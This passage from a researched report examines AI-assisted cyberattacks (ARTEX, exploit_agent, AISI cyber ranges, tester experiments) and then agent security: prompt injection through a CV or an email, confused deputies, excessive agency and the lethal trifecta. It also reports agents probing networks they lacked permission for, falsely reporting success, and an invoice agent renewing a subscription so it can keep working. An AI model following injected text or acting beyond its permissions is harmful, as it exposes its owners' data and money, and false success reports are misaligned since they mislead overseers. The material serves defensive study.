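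The first known abuse of ARTEX came within weeks of its release, which the FBI dates to July and Greig to August. The developer, whom Greig describes as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, said that the tool was meant for authorised tests and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. He withdrew it on 8 October, but by then other people had made copies and modified versions, and a commercial edition existed.

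In early November, the security firm Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and such a search misses installations on private networks. The tool is widespread, but this count doesn't measure how many attackers use it.

ARTEX also makes it harder for AI companies to stop misuse. The attackers' installations that investigators examined most often used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models. If one provider closes an attacker's account, the attacker can connect a different model and keep the rest of the system. Riley reports that a suspected Chinese group, which Google calls UNC6508, appears to have avoided providers altogether by installing freely downloadable models in cloud systems it had hacked, where no AI company could see the requests. Such an attack would leave no provider logs like the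 ones Anthropic used to investigate GTG-1002.

The FBI published its alert during a run of technical failures at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation authority. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) notes that no evidence links these failures to ARTEX.

### Switzerland's first confirmed cases

Eleven days after the FBI's warning, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed attacks by AI agents. It had received the reports within the previous few days. Its advisory, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, states that every attack known at that point had succeeded.

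Two days later, the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave slightly different figures in an interview with the public broadcaster SRF. He said there had been five confirmed attacks, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, water and telecoms suppliers, and two of those three succeeded. Constantin (2026) notes in *Swiss cyber chief* that nobody explained the change. A fifth, unsuccessful case may have been reported between the two statements.

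Schütz said there had been no major outages. The agency did not name the victims, and the attackers' identity and tools remain unclear. The advisory mentions ARTEX and a similar program, CyberStrikeAI, but only as examples of attack agents that people can reach over the internet. The number of such agents had almost doubled since October.

The four successes among the five reported attacks are weak evidence of how often agents succeed, because victims are more likely to report an attack that worked. An organisation that finds an intruder in its systems has a reason to call the authorities, while one that blocks an agent at its login page may never notice, or may mistake the attempt for the automated password guessing that every public website receives. The smaller companies among the victims reported voluntarily, which makes this bias stronger. If agents had attacked a thousand Swiss companies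 that month and failed at nearly all of them, the agency could have received the same five reports.

The Swiss cases are better evidence of how the agents get in. According to the agency, the agents try factory-set and other weak passwords, look for software reachable online that has published flaws, and switch to another familiar technique when a defence stops them. Schütz said agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. The agency now tells companies to install critical updates for software reachable online within 24 hours. Under that advice, the dental wholesaler, which planned to install Tuesday's fix on Saturday, would have to install it by Wednesday.

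Other European agencies reported similar attacks the same week, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Italy's national incident response team had itself observed cases of agents breaking into many systems within a few hours. Britain's NCSC had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. Some of these attacks interrupted online services, while others gave the attackers a base for further attacks by agents. Because these agencies don't sell AI models or security software, their reports are a useful check on claims by companies that do, but they published few details that outsiders could verify.

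### Where attacking agents fail

Agents that try many things in a short time attract attention. The FBI says ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may set off alarms. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns that Unit 42 tracked, in which agents used standard tools against several kinds of system and left distinct traces.

Italy's response team says, however, that each action looks like normal use on its own. Defenders can recognise the attack only from context, such as where requests come from, how quickly they arrive, how much data moves and the order of events. Software that watches for these patterns and automatically cuts off suspicious accounts could stop an agent in time. An alert left in someone's inbox overnight would be too late, even if the attack was conspicuous.

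Some of the agents' false reports are easier to correct than others. If an agent claims that a password works, the harness can test the claim by logging in. If it claims that a document contains valuable trade secrets, someone who knows the industry has to read the document to check. Agents will therefore probably become reliable at getting into systems before they become reliable at judging what they find there. That judgment matters more to a spy, who wants a few important documents, than to a thief who takes everything and threatens to publish it.

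The main record of these false reports also dates from 2025, and models have improved considerably since then. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's analysts expect the attacks to become stealthier and need fewer people as the tools and models get better. Noise and false reports are therefore poor long-term protection.

So far, most attacking agents have also depended on weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. Markovic quotes Google as saying that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still using stolen credentials and unpatched systems. Britain's NCSC lists passwords left in published code, faulty settings and services that require no login. Mandiant wrote that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from human and systemic failures. Those failures can also let an agent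 in, for example when it guesses a default password that nobody changed.

This dependence limits what agents can do to a well-run network, but companies often leave known flaws open because repairs take staff time and interrupt business. Many escaped attack because attackers were busy with other targets. The limit is also not permanent. The students in Changsha used Claude to search for zero-days, and exploit_agent attacked flaws soon after their fixes came out.

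### "No human in the loop"

Riley reports that in September 2026, Google had not seen a fully autonomous series of attack steps used against real targets. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group analysts had found exploit_agent and reported in *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

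The phrase accurately describes those two stages, but not the whole operation. Somebody set up the server, obtained access to the models and decided that the agents should attack popular web applications. The stolen data suggested a focus on French media and education sites, which was probably chosen by a person rather than a model. The FBI notes that a person sets the objective for ARTEX too. GTG-1002's operators also approved each move into a new phase.

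How much attackers leave to agents seems to depend partly on how much a mistake would hurt them. A spy who wants one ministry's files may get only one chance. If an agent makes a clumsy mistake, the ministry finds the intruder and closes the way in, so ten minutes of human review is worthwhile. Someone who attacks every website running an outdated program loses almost nothing when an agent fails at one of them, and reviewing each site would take longer than the attack. One would therefore expect human involvement to disappear first from mass attacks on known flaws, which is what Google found.

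In such an attack, the attacker only partly chooses the victims. He picks a program with a flaw, and the agents find out which organisations use it. He may not learn a victim's name until he looks through the stolen data, and he may never look. He is just as responsible, but he can attack more organisations because he doesn't have to identify them himself.

Humans are still more clearly involved in using what an attack obtains. GTG-1002 apparently passed its access on to other teams for longer operations, and a criminal with thousands of passwords still has to sell them or make money from them some other way. One recent operation nearly removed the need for that step. Greig reports that Amazon found China-linked groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models on a large scale. The stolen keys covered the cost of the models that searched for more keys, so the operation could continue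 without anyone having to sell what it stole.

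## How much AI helps attackers, and which ones

In January 2025, Google reviewed how state-backed hackers and criminals were using its Gemini model. It judged that AI made them more productive but had not given them new capabilities. Google could see only their requests to Gemini, which were mostly for help with research, writing and fixing code. The judgement is now largely out of date, because Google's analysts have since reported a zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI, and AI agents that attacked newly fixed flaws by themselves.

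The distinction it drew was also less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker who does familiar things several times faster can break into companies that weren't previously worth his time, even though he has no novel capability. Uplift is a more useful measure because it includes speed.

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps attackers is to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. Nobody can do this with working criminals, so researchers also study AI companies' records, conversations on criminal forums, published incidents and tests of what models can do alone. These sources show how attackers use AI or what it could do for them, but researchers have to infer how much it helps.

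### What AI adds for trained testers

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 40 penetration testers. The researchers paired testers with similar experience and gave AI to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Each tester then spent eight hours attacking an identical copy of a simulated company network, starting with a single internet address and a list of the networks they had permission to attack. All 40 had a standard set of free attack tools, and the AI group could also use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model.

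Reviewers checked the weaknesses each tester reported and scored each confirmed one from 1 to 8, with 8 for complete control of a system. The researchers also ran the same AI agent once with no person involved.

| Result | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of confirmed weaknesses | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
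| Got into the internal network | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Acted outside the permitted networks | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |
| Total actions outside the permitted networks | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI found more weaknesses and scored higher. Testers with AI found an average of 9.4 serious weaknesses each, compared with 4.1 for those without it. They also found weaknesses in more systems, an average of 5.7 compared with 2.6. The AI cost about $7.50 per tester, or 5% of each tester's $150 fee.

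A thief would care most about the internal network. All 40 testers broke into something in the outer part, which anyone could reach from the internet, but only 15% of those without AI reached the internal network, compared with 65% of those with it. If every company's network were like this one and each attempt took eight hours, testers would work an average of about 53 hours for each internal network they reached without AI, and about 12 hours with it.

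Testers who got inside found weaknesses in about eight systems on average, with or without AI. These averages don't show how much AI helped after entry, because the two sets of people aren't comparable. The three who got in without AI were probably among the best in their group, while the 13 who got in with AI included people who would otherwise have failed.

The experiment is fair in one important respect, because the testers without AI could still download ready-made tools, as an attacker without AI could. But the comparison may exaggerate the uplift, because people who suddenly have to work without a familiar tool may do worse than people who never had it. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 95% had used language models for it in the past year. A stronger model, however, would probably have helped the AI group more. The network had firewalls,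 but the researchers don't mention anyone watching it for intruders, so the results don't show how often AI users would get caught.

The highest score, 158, came from a tester without AI, while the best AI user scored 135. A single top score depends heavily on who happened to be in which group, but testers without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the AI group found, 11 of them serious. Of the 13 AI users who got inside the network, 12 entered through the same web application. Two of the three testers who got in without AI went through the network's gateway, where nobody in the AI group succeeded. Attackers who rely on the same model may therefore find many of the same openings, and a defender could find those first by running that model on its own network.

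How the testers used the AI also mattered. Of two testers who used about the same amount of computing, one gave the AI 14 instructions or corrections and scored 12, while the other gave 83 and scored 135. Across the group, people who intervened more often tended to score higher, although this may partly be because a tester who is making progress has more decisions to make. In two other cases, the AI reported that it had run out of ways to get further. One tester stopped, while the other told the AI to keep looking, and the AI later got into the internal network.

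The AI group also created more work for reviewers. Its members reported 411 weaknesses, three times as many as the other group, and reviewers rejected about a quarter of them, compared with about a fifth of the other group's. Criminals don't have to write accurate reports for clients, but they lose time when an agent falsely reports success.

Four of the AI users accounted for 87% of the actions outside the permitted networks. For a lawful tester, such actions could mean attacking a company that never agreed to it. A criminal works without permission anyway, but he may still not want his agent to attract attention by probing networks he didn't choose.

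### What models can do without a person

Working alone, the agent found more weaknesses than the average tester with AI, but it never got past the outer network. It stayed on one website, finding flaws that didn't help it get further. One tester's AI got stuck on the same site, but the tester sent it back to a different application, and it got inside from there. The agent ran only once, so it's hard to know whether it was unlucky. It also used an inexpensive model, and the strongest models do far better.

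Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks to test how well AI models can attack them. One, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

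With so few attempts, the increase from three successes to six could be chance. The difference is much clearer in the latest result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every run they completed, without human help, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that Britain's NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

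Such tests are designed to measure what a model can do under favourable conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or block this kind of work. In the April test, according to Computing, the model also had explicit instructions and network access. The results are therefore better evidence of what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model than of what one can do with an ordinary account.

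Models that anyone can download and run without a provider's controls have been less capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, examined one such Chinese model in July, shortly before its planned release for download. Kimi K3 performed significantly below the leading models at writing exploits and at attacking The Last Ones. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly connected the attack framework to Chinese models. Their results are therefore probably closer to those of Yu and colleagues' testers, who used a model from the same DeepSeek series, than to AISI's.

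AISI's tests alone don't measure uplift either, because the result is the same whoever uses the model. A model that can break into a network on its own might give a beginner a completely new ability, while an expert who could have done the same work would mainly save time.

### What attackers use AI for

Real attackers have mostly used AI to prepare attacks. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 (67%) sought help with malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used a model to move from one machine to another inside a network (lateral movement). About 84% of the users wanted help avoiding defences. Some methods common in real attacks on company networks, including ways of taking over cloud systems, rarely appeared.

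An attacker who asks for ransomware is easier to recognise than one who asks for a command that a network administrator might also use, so Anthropic's records may understate how often attackers use AI after a break-in.

On criminal forums, Hughes and colleagues found the clearest adoption in schemes that criminals had already automated before chatbots existed. These include filling websites with generated text to earn advertising money, running large numbers of fake social media accounts, and chatting with romance scam victims. Each page or conversation earns little, so criminals need many of them, and a model can generate them at low cost.

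The researchers read only a small part of their archive of more than 100 million posts. They searched it for AI-related words and kept about 98,000 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these, and one of them read more than 20,000 others. They later analysed another 575 from a sample that ran to July 2026. They also tried using an AI model to categorise the discussions, but its categories were almost always wrong.

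Forum members often discussed chatbots advertised as hacking assistants without safeguards, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with them. The apparent developers of one said it offered nothing people couldn't get elsewhere. Many newcomers also wanted the company and recognition of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot could not give them that. These findings came from reading the discussions, and a count of AI-related words, like the one on Dread, would have missed them.

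AI has also made some criminals' lives harder. Romance scammers complained that potential victims were talking to chatbots instead. Since January 2026, people have repeatedly posted about programs they built with AI and complained that nobody will pay for them. Others reported that prices for software work were falling. Writing programs faster no longer earns much extra when everybody can do it. In one discussion of members' finances, people described doing low-paid manual work alongside fraud.

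One objection is that successful criminals don't explain their methods on forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see closed groups, but they argue that sellers would advertise AI tools that worked, and that guides and support services would follow, as happened with earlier tools. This argument is convincing for products sold for profit, but less so for a method that stops working once many people copy it, because whoever discovers it has a good reason to keep it secret.

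There is also a problem of timing. The data end on 10 July 2026, before the first known attacks with ARTEX.

### Whether attackers rely on AI more than before

Guru and colleagues tried to measure how the danger from AI-assisted attackers was changing. They gave each banned account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

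Conventional risk formulas multiply their parts, so the total is zero if any part is zero. Somebody who built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Anthropic wants to catch that person before there is a victim, so it adds the parts instead. That makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, but the score can rise without any increase in damage.

The jump may also look larger than the change behind it. A typical account still used AI for 16 different techniques. Cases where AI helped develop attack tools fell by 12%, and cases where it helped look up accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, which are fairly modest shifts. If many accounts scored just below the boundary between low and medium risk, a small increase would have moved many of them over it. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that Anthropic's detection improved, which may have brought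 more dangerous users into the sample. They still think attackers are moving from preparation towards work inside victims' networks, and the September 2026 cases that Anthropic published later fit that view.

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public ledger started by the security writer Daniel Miessler, shows a steeper rise. It collects published reports of attacks in which somebody used AI or credibly appears to have done so, and by 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries going back to 2023. The ledger separates attacks in which AI assisted a person from those in which AI did some of the attacking semi-autonomously or on its own. The second group made up none of the 27 incidents in 2024, 13 of the 80 in 2025, and 79 of the 177 (45%) so far in 2026.

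The ledger covers only attacks that used AI, so 45% is not the share of all cyberattacks that AI carries out. The ledger is also an incomplete record of AI-assisted crime. It has 80 entries for 2025, when the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints linked to AI. Journalists and security companies are much more likely to write about an agent that broke into a bank than about another scam email that a chatbot translated. If reporters became more interested in agents during 2026, the autonomous share would have risen even if attackers did nothing differently.

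Entries can also cluster. Five of the 27 for 2024 are about hacking groups using ChatGPT, and the ledger dates all five to February. Some entries are failed attempts, such as a call that imitated the voice of the head of LastPass, a password-storage company. Another entry appears to be about the British ransomware seller, for whom Anthropic reported no victims. The total is best read as a count of stories about attackers and AI, whether they involve many victims or none.

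Each entry is graded by the strength of its evidence. An incident counts as confirmed if the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as account records or recovered instructions. Of the 289 incidents, 146 are confirmed, 110 have strong evidence, usually a security company's inference from traces in the code, and 33 are only suspected. A confirmed incident may still depend on one organisation's word, since only 57 of the 289 have two or more independent publishers.

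*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) also describes a companion index of 154 freely available harnesses for attacking computers. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and seven of those are linked to confirmed breaches. Miessler warns that both collections certainly have gaps and mistakes. Still, the small number suggests that publishing an attack tool rarely leads to known criminal use, and that a few popular tools like ARTEX matter far more than the rest.

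The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. Anthropic's records and the ledger could both overstate the size, but they are consistent with the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in autumn 2026.

### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement between the sources comes from differences in whom they cover, when, and what they measure. A reader of only the forum study could reasonably conclude that AI has changed little about hacking, while AISI's results alone might suggest that any criminal can break into any company.

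| Source | Who or what it covers | When | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 40 trained testers | 2026 | What people achieve with and without AI |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 accounts that Anthropic banned | March 2025 to March 2026 | What attackers ask a model to do |
| Hughes and colleagues | Members of open criminal forums | November 2022 to July 2026 | What people write about using AI |
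| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Attacks that somebody published | January 2023 to November 2026 | How many reports involve AI, and its role |
| AISI | Leading models without safeguards | April to December 2026 | Whether a model can complete an attack |

The dates alone explain much of the difference between the forum discussions and AISI's test results. In April, the best model AISI had tested could defeat a weakly protected network less than a third of the time, and by December two models could reliably defeat a better protected one. Most of the forum discussions are older than both results. A member who complained in 2024 that a chatbot couldn't write working code was probably right, but that complaint is weak evidence of what an agent can do now.

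The same attack can also look different depending on the source. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese espionage group, the maximum risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used AI for at least as many techniques as the group's 30, but GTG-1002 was more dangerous because of the way its harness connected them. A list of incidents would count the whole campaign once. Hughes and colleagues would not have found it, since state hackers don't ask for advice on public forums.

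None of the five sources measures what attackers ultimately gain. Yu and colleagues' testers stopped once they had demonstrated a weakness, and AISI's models attacked simulated companies with no money to steal.

### Beginners and experts

People who discuss AI and crime often claim either that a person no longer needs to know how to hack, because the model supplies that knowledge, or that AI mainly helps people who are already good at hacking.

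Guru and colleagues offer statistical support for the first claim. They estimated each user's technical skill and compared it with the rest of the risk score. The correlation was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so unskilled users were often nearly as worrying as skilled ones. The researchers concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they get AI to combine the steps of an attack.

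However, the risk score doesn't measure success. A beginner who asks for help with a dangerous attack may score highly even if the attack never works. Anthropic also had to judge people's skill from what they did with its models, so an expert who delegates everything can look like a beginner. Getting an AI to combine the steps of an attack took considerable skill when GTG-1002 built its own harness in 2025, but takes less now that attackers can download one like ARTEX.

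The second claim has more direct evidence. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, people who could already program benefited more from AI than beginners did. VoidLink's developer and the students in Changsha also had relevant skills. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the tester who refused to accept that the AI had run out of options did better than the one who believed it.

But the experiment doesn't show that the best testers gained the most, and if anything it suggests that AI brought average testers closer to them. The median score was 13 without AI and 56.5 with it, while the top score was no higher with AI than without. The experiment also can't show how AI affects beginners, because all 40 participants had practical experience, and 26 had either tested independently for a sustained period or done extensive work on real systems.

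These findings are consistent with each other if AI most helps attackers of intermediate skill, who know enough to give it a sensible goal and notice when it has gone wrong. Beginners may get more from a ready-made kit. Experts mostly save time, though that can matter a lot if they have many targets.

Experts could benefit most from AI individually while beginners cause most of the increase in crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI lets an expert carry out 30 break-ins a month instead of ten, and lets a beginner carry out one instead of none. If there are 100 such beginners for every expert, the beginners together add 100 break-ins a month, while the expert adds 20. Hughes and colleagues saw little sign of an influx of beginners up to mid-2026. They thought AI might do more to increase crime through the job market, if skilled programmers who lose their jobs turn to fraud.

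Safeguards also hinder beginners more than experts. Much of what a skilled criminal wants from a model is ordinary programming help that no provider would block, but a beginner who wants the model to plan and carry out the whole attack has to ask for what safeguards are meant to stop. Forum members grew more frustrated with these restrictions after 2024, and Hughes and colleagues concluded that the restrictions make it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale.

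An expert's advantage over a beginner depends on what the model can't do. Yu and colleagues' testers had to tell their model when to give up on one target and try another, but the models that defeated Zero Energy made such decisions themselves. If models with that ability become available without effective safeguards, a beginner will need much less knowledge to break into a network. He will still need skills that aren't mainly technical, such as choosing a victim, understanding what he has stolen and getting paid for it.

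## Why broad tool permissions increase the damage

The agent that worked alone in Yu and colleagues' experiment could go outside the networks it had permission to attack because a rule set that limit but no technical barrier enforced it. Agents that ordinary organisations install to answer email, write code or pay bills can also be technically able to do things their owners don't want.

Suppose the dental wholesaler's invoice agent can read the company's email, search the customer database and schedule payments. An employee who is about to resign might ask it for the customer list. An intruder with the sales manager's password might do the same instead of searching the network himself. An attacker might also put an instruction in a supplier's invoice for the agent to send the list to an outside address. Even without an attacker, the agent might attach the wrong file to a routine reply.

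An AI agent can leak data because of a malicious user, a stolen account, planted text or a simple mistake. These causes differ in likelihood and require different defences, but the worst possible leak is the same in all four cases because the agent can't expose a database it can't open. A wholesaler's agent that pays suppliers doesn't need customer records, so removing its access to them prevents it from leaking them, whatever the cause, without affecting its work.

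OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that install agents, describes this limit in several ways. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can read, do or contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible after all controls are applied. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious thing it can finish before somebody else has to make a decision. An agent that drafts replies to customers may need a person's approval to send them, but by then it has already read the customers' files and might disclose them through another tool that needs no approval.

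A limit can also apply to the wrong thing. If the wholesaler's agent can't pay more than $5,000 at a time but can make any number of payments, it could still send out $980,000 in 200 payments of $4,900. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but the renewal would commit its owner to a contract that nobody asked for.

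### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege, which is to give programs and people no more access than they need. They said its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The rule also shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have misused any particular privilege.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system refuse access unless somebody has granted it, because mistakes then come to light quickly. Their reasoning helps explain why organisations so often give agents more access than their tasks require. An agent with too little access fails at its task and someone complains, but nobody notices excess access until something goes wrong, because the agent works normally.

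A program can also do harm with access it needs for its work. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write to its own folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write there.

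The compiler had used its own authority to do something for a customer who had no right to do it. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. The compiler had authority from both its owner and its user, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's solution was to hand over each right together with the file it applies to. The compiler would get the right to write the statistics file from its owner and the right to write the notes from the customer. The customer had no right to write the billing records, and so could not pass one on.

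Many tools for AI agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents find and use tools offered by separate programs called servers. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that many MCP servers reuse an earlier authorisation without checking who is making the new request, so a caller with no permissions can use access granted to someone else. The flaw was widespread in published code, but the researchers tested servers only on their own machines, so the results don't show how many live systems an attacker could abuse this way.

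### Why language models are easy to confuse

A programmer can fix a program like Tymshare's compiler because its code handles the statistics and the customer's notes in different places. A language model has no such separation. It receives its owner's instructions, the user's request, and the emails, web pages and files it reads as one long sequence of tokens, or small pieces of text, so it can't reliably distinguish its owner's words from a stranger's.

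Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to assess job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction.

David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent that attack by sending the form's contents to the database separately from the commands, so the database never runs the contents as commands. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, and David C thinks they may never have one.

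Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, for example by training a model to prioritise its owner's instructions. But an attacker can reword the injected text and try again. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) criticises companies that sell filters said to catch 95% of attacks. If each of 50 differently worded emails had an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one got through.

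David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. Many injections will do less harm, but developers can work out what the tools allow even when they can't predict what an attacker will write.

### Excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, calls this problem excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as a vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". OWASP attributes the problem to too many functions, too much permission and too much autonomy.

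An agent has too many functions if, for example, it only needs to read documents but its add-on can also change and delete them. It has too much permission if an add-on meant only to read from a database uses an account that can also delete records. It has too much autonomy if it can delete a user's documents without asking anyone to confirm.

Functions belong to the tool, while permissions belong to the account the tool uses. OWASP also describes an add-on that should open only one user's files but logs in with an account that can open everyone's. This can turn an agent into a confused deputy. If the sales manager's assistant worked this way, the intruder with her password could use it to read files that her own account can't open.

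In another of OWASP's examples, an assistant summarises a user's incoming email through an add-on that can also send messages. A stranger sends the user an email instructing the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The theft works only if the add-on can send email, the account it uses has permission to send, and nobody has to approve the message.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's August 2026 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection stayed first, and disclosure of sensitive information came second. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other seven, which include compromised suppliers, tampered training data and misinformation.

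OWASP (2026) compiled the list from expert opinion and thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection made the top ten because of expert opinion, and would not have made it on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to prevent it, so that few successful attacks become public. That may be true but is hard to check. Incident records may also mention a leak without identifying the planted text that caused it.

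Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says expert opinion matches the records most clearly on excessive agency.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate list of risks for agents. Several entries involve excessive agency, though none is devoted to it. One covers the misuse of legitimate tools, which can result from too much privilege, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Another covers agents that reuse, extend or leak access they have inherited. The list also includes planted text that changes an agent's goal, and errors that spread from one automated system to the next.

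### Dangerous combinations

A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who can put text in front of an agent with all three can tell it to find private data and send it to him. The attack needs all three because the attacker must have a way to give the agent instructions, something to steal and a way to receive it.

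Suppose the wholesaler starts with an agent that only reads suppliers' invoices. The IT employee connects it to the company's purchasing records so that it can check prices, and later adds a tool for answering suppliers' questions by email. Each addition is useful and looks harmless by itself. But before the agent could send email, a planted sentence in an invoice could at worst make it approve a wrong price. Now the sentence can also make it send a supplier the prices the wholesaler pays that supplier's competitors.

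Ways to send data out are easy to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can pass on stolen information by loading an image from a website or giving the user a link to click. Software makers have usually closed such routes soon after researchers reported them, but they can't do this for a customer who combines tools from several companies, which MCP encourages. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the standard, notes that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined abilities of all its tools.

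Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, it requires human supervision or another reliable check. The rule covers more than theft, because an agent that follows instructions planted in its input can delete a database without sending any data out.

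An agent can follow Meta's rule and still be dangerous. Meta describes a coding agent that can change a company's internal systems but reads only material from trusted authors. Text from strangers shouldn't reach the agent, but its own mistakes could still bring those systems down. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and says the rule should supplement least privilege rather than replace it.

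An agent can also build up a dangerous combination of permissions over time. Suppose it reads the customer database, loses access to it, and then starts reading web pages. The customers' details may still be in the text it is working with. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) therefore proposes judging an agent by all the access it has had since its session began.

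### Two hundred unattended actions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 200 actions while nobody is watching, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm. The chance that all 200 are harmless is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one harmful action is about 18%.

Suppose also that a harmful action destroys every project the agent can reach, and that each project costs $20,000 to rebuild. An agent with access to one project can destroy $20,000 worth of work, and the average loss is about $3,600 per run of 200 actions. An agent with access to fifty projects is equally likely to take a harmful action, but it can destroy $1 million worth of work, and the average loss rises to about $181,000 per run.

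To bring the average loss back to $3,600 by making the agent more reliable, the owner would have to cut the chance of harm from one in 1,000 actions to about one in 55,000. Removing access to 49 of the projects lowers the average loss by the same amount and doesn't require a better model.

Many mistakes damage only the project the agent is working on, so access to other projects doesn't make them worse. If one accident in ten destroyed everything within reach and the rest destroyed a single project, the average accident would cost $118,000 with access to fifty projects, still about six times the cost with access to one. An attacker who wants to extort the owner would try to destroy everything within reach in every attack.

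An agent that has misunderstood its task or read planted text may repeat the same error many times. The assumption that actions are independent understates this danger, because it puts the chance of more than one harmful action in a run below 2%. Suppose instead that only one run in 1,000 goes wrong, but all 200 actions in that run are harmful. The average risk is still 0.1% per action, and the chance of any harm in a run falls from 18% to 0.1%. But a run that goes wrong could destroy all fifty projects, even if each action damages only one. An owner who tested the agent on 100 runs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no problem.

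The 0.1% can also rise under attack. A company might measure it during ordinary work, but an attacker looks for text that makes the agent cause harm much more often, and reuses whatever succeeds. The same text may also work against other companies that give the same model similar tools, so many could suffer losses at once.

### How much unneeded access agents hold

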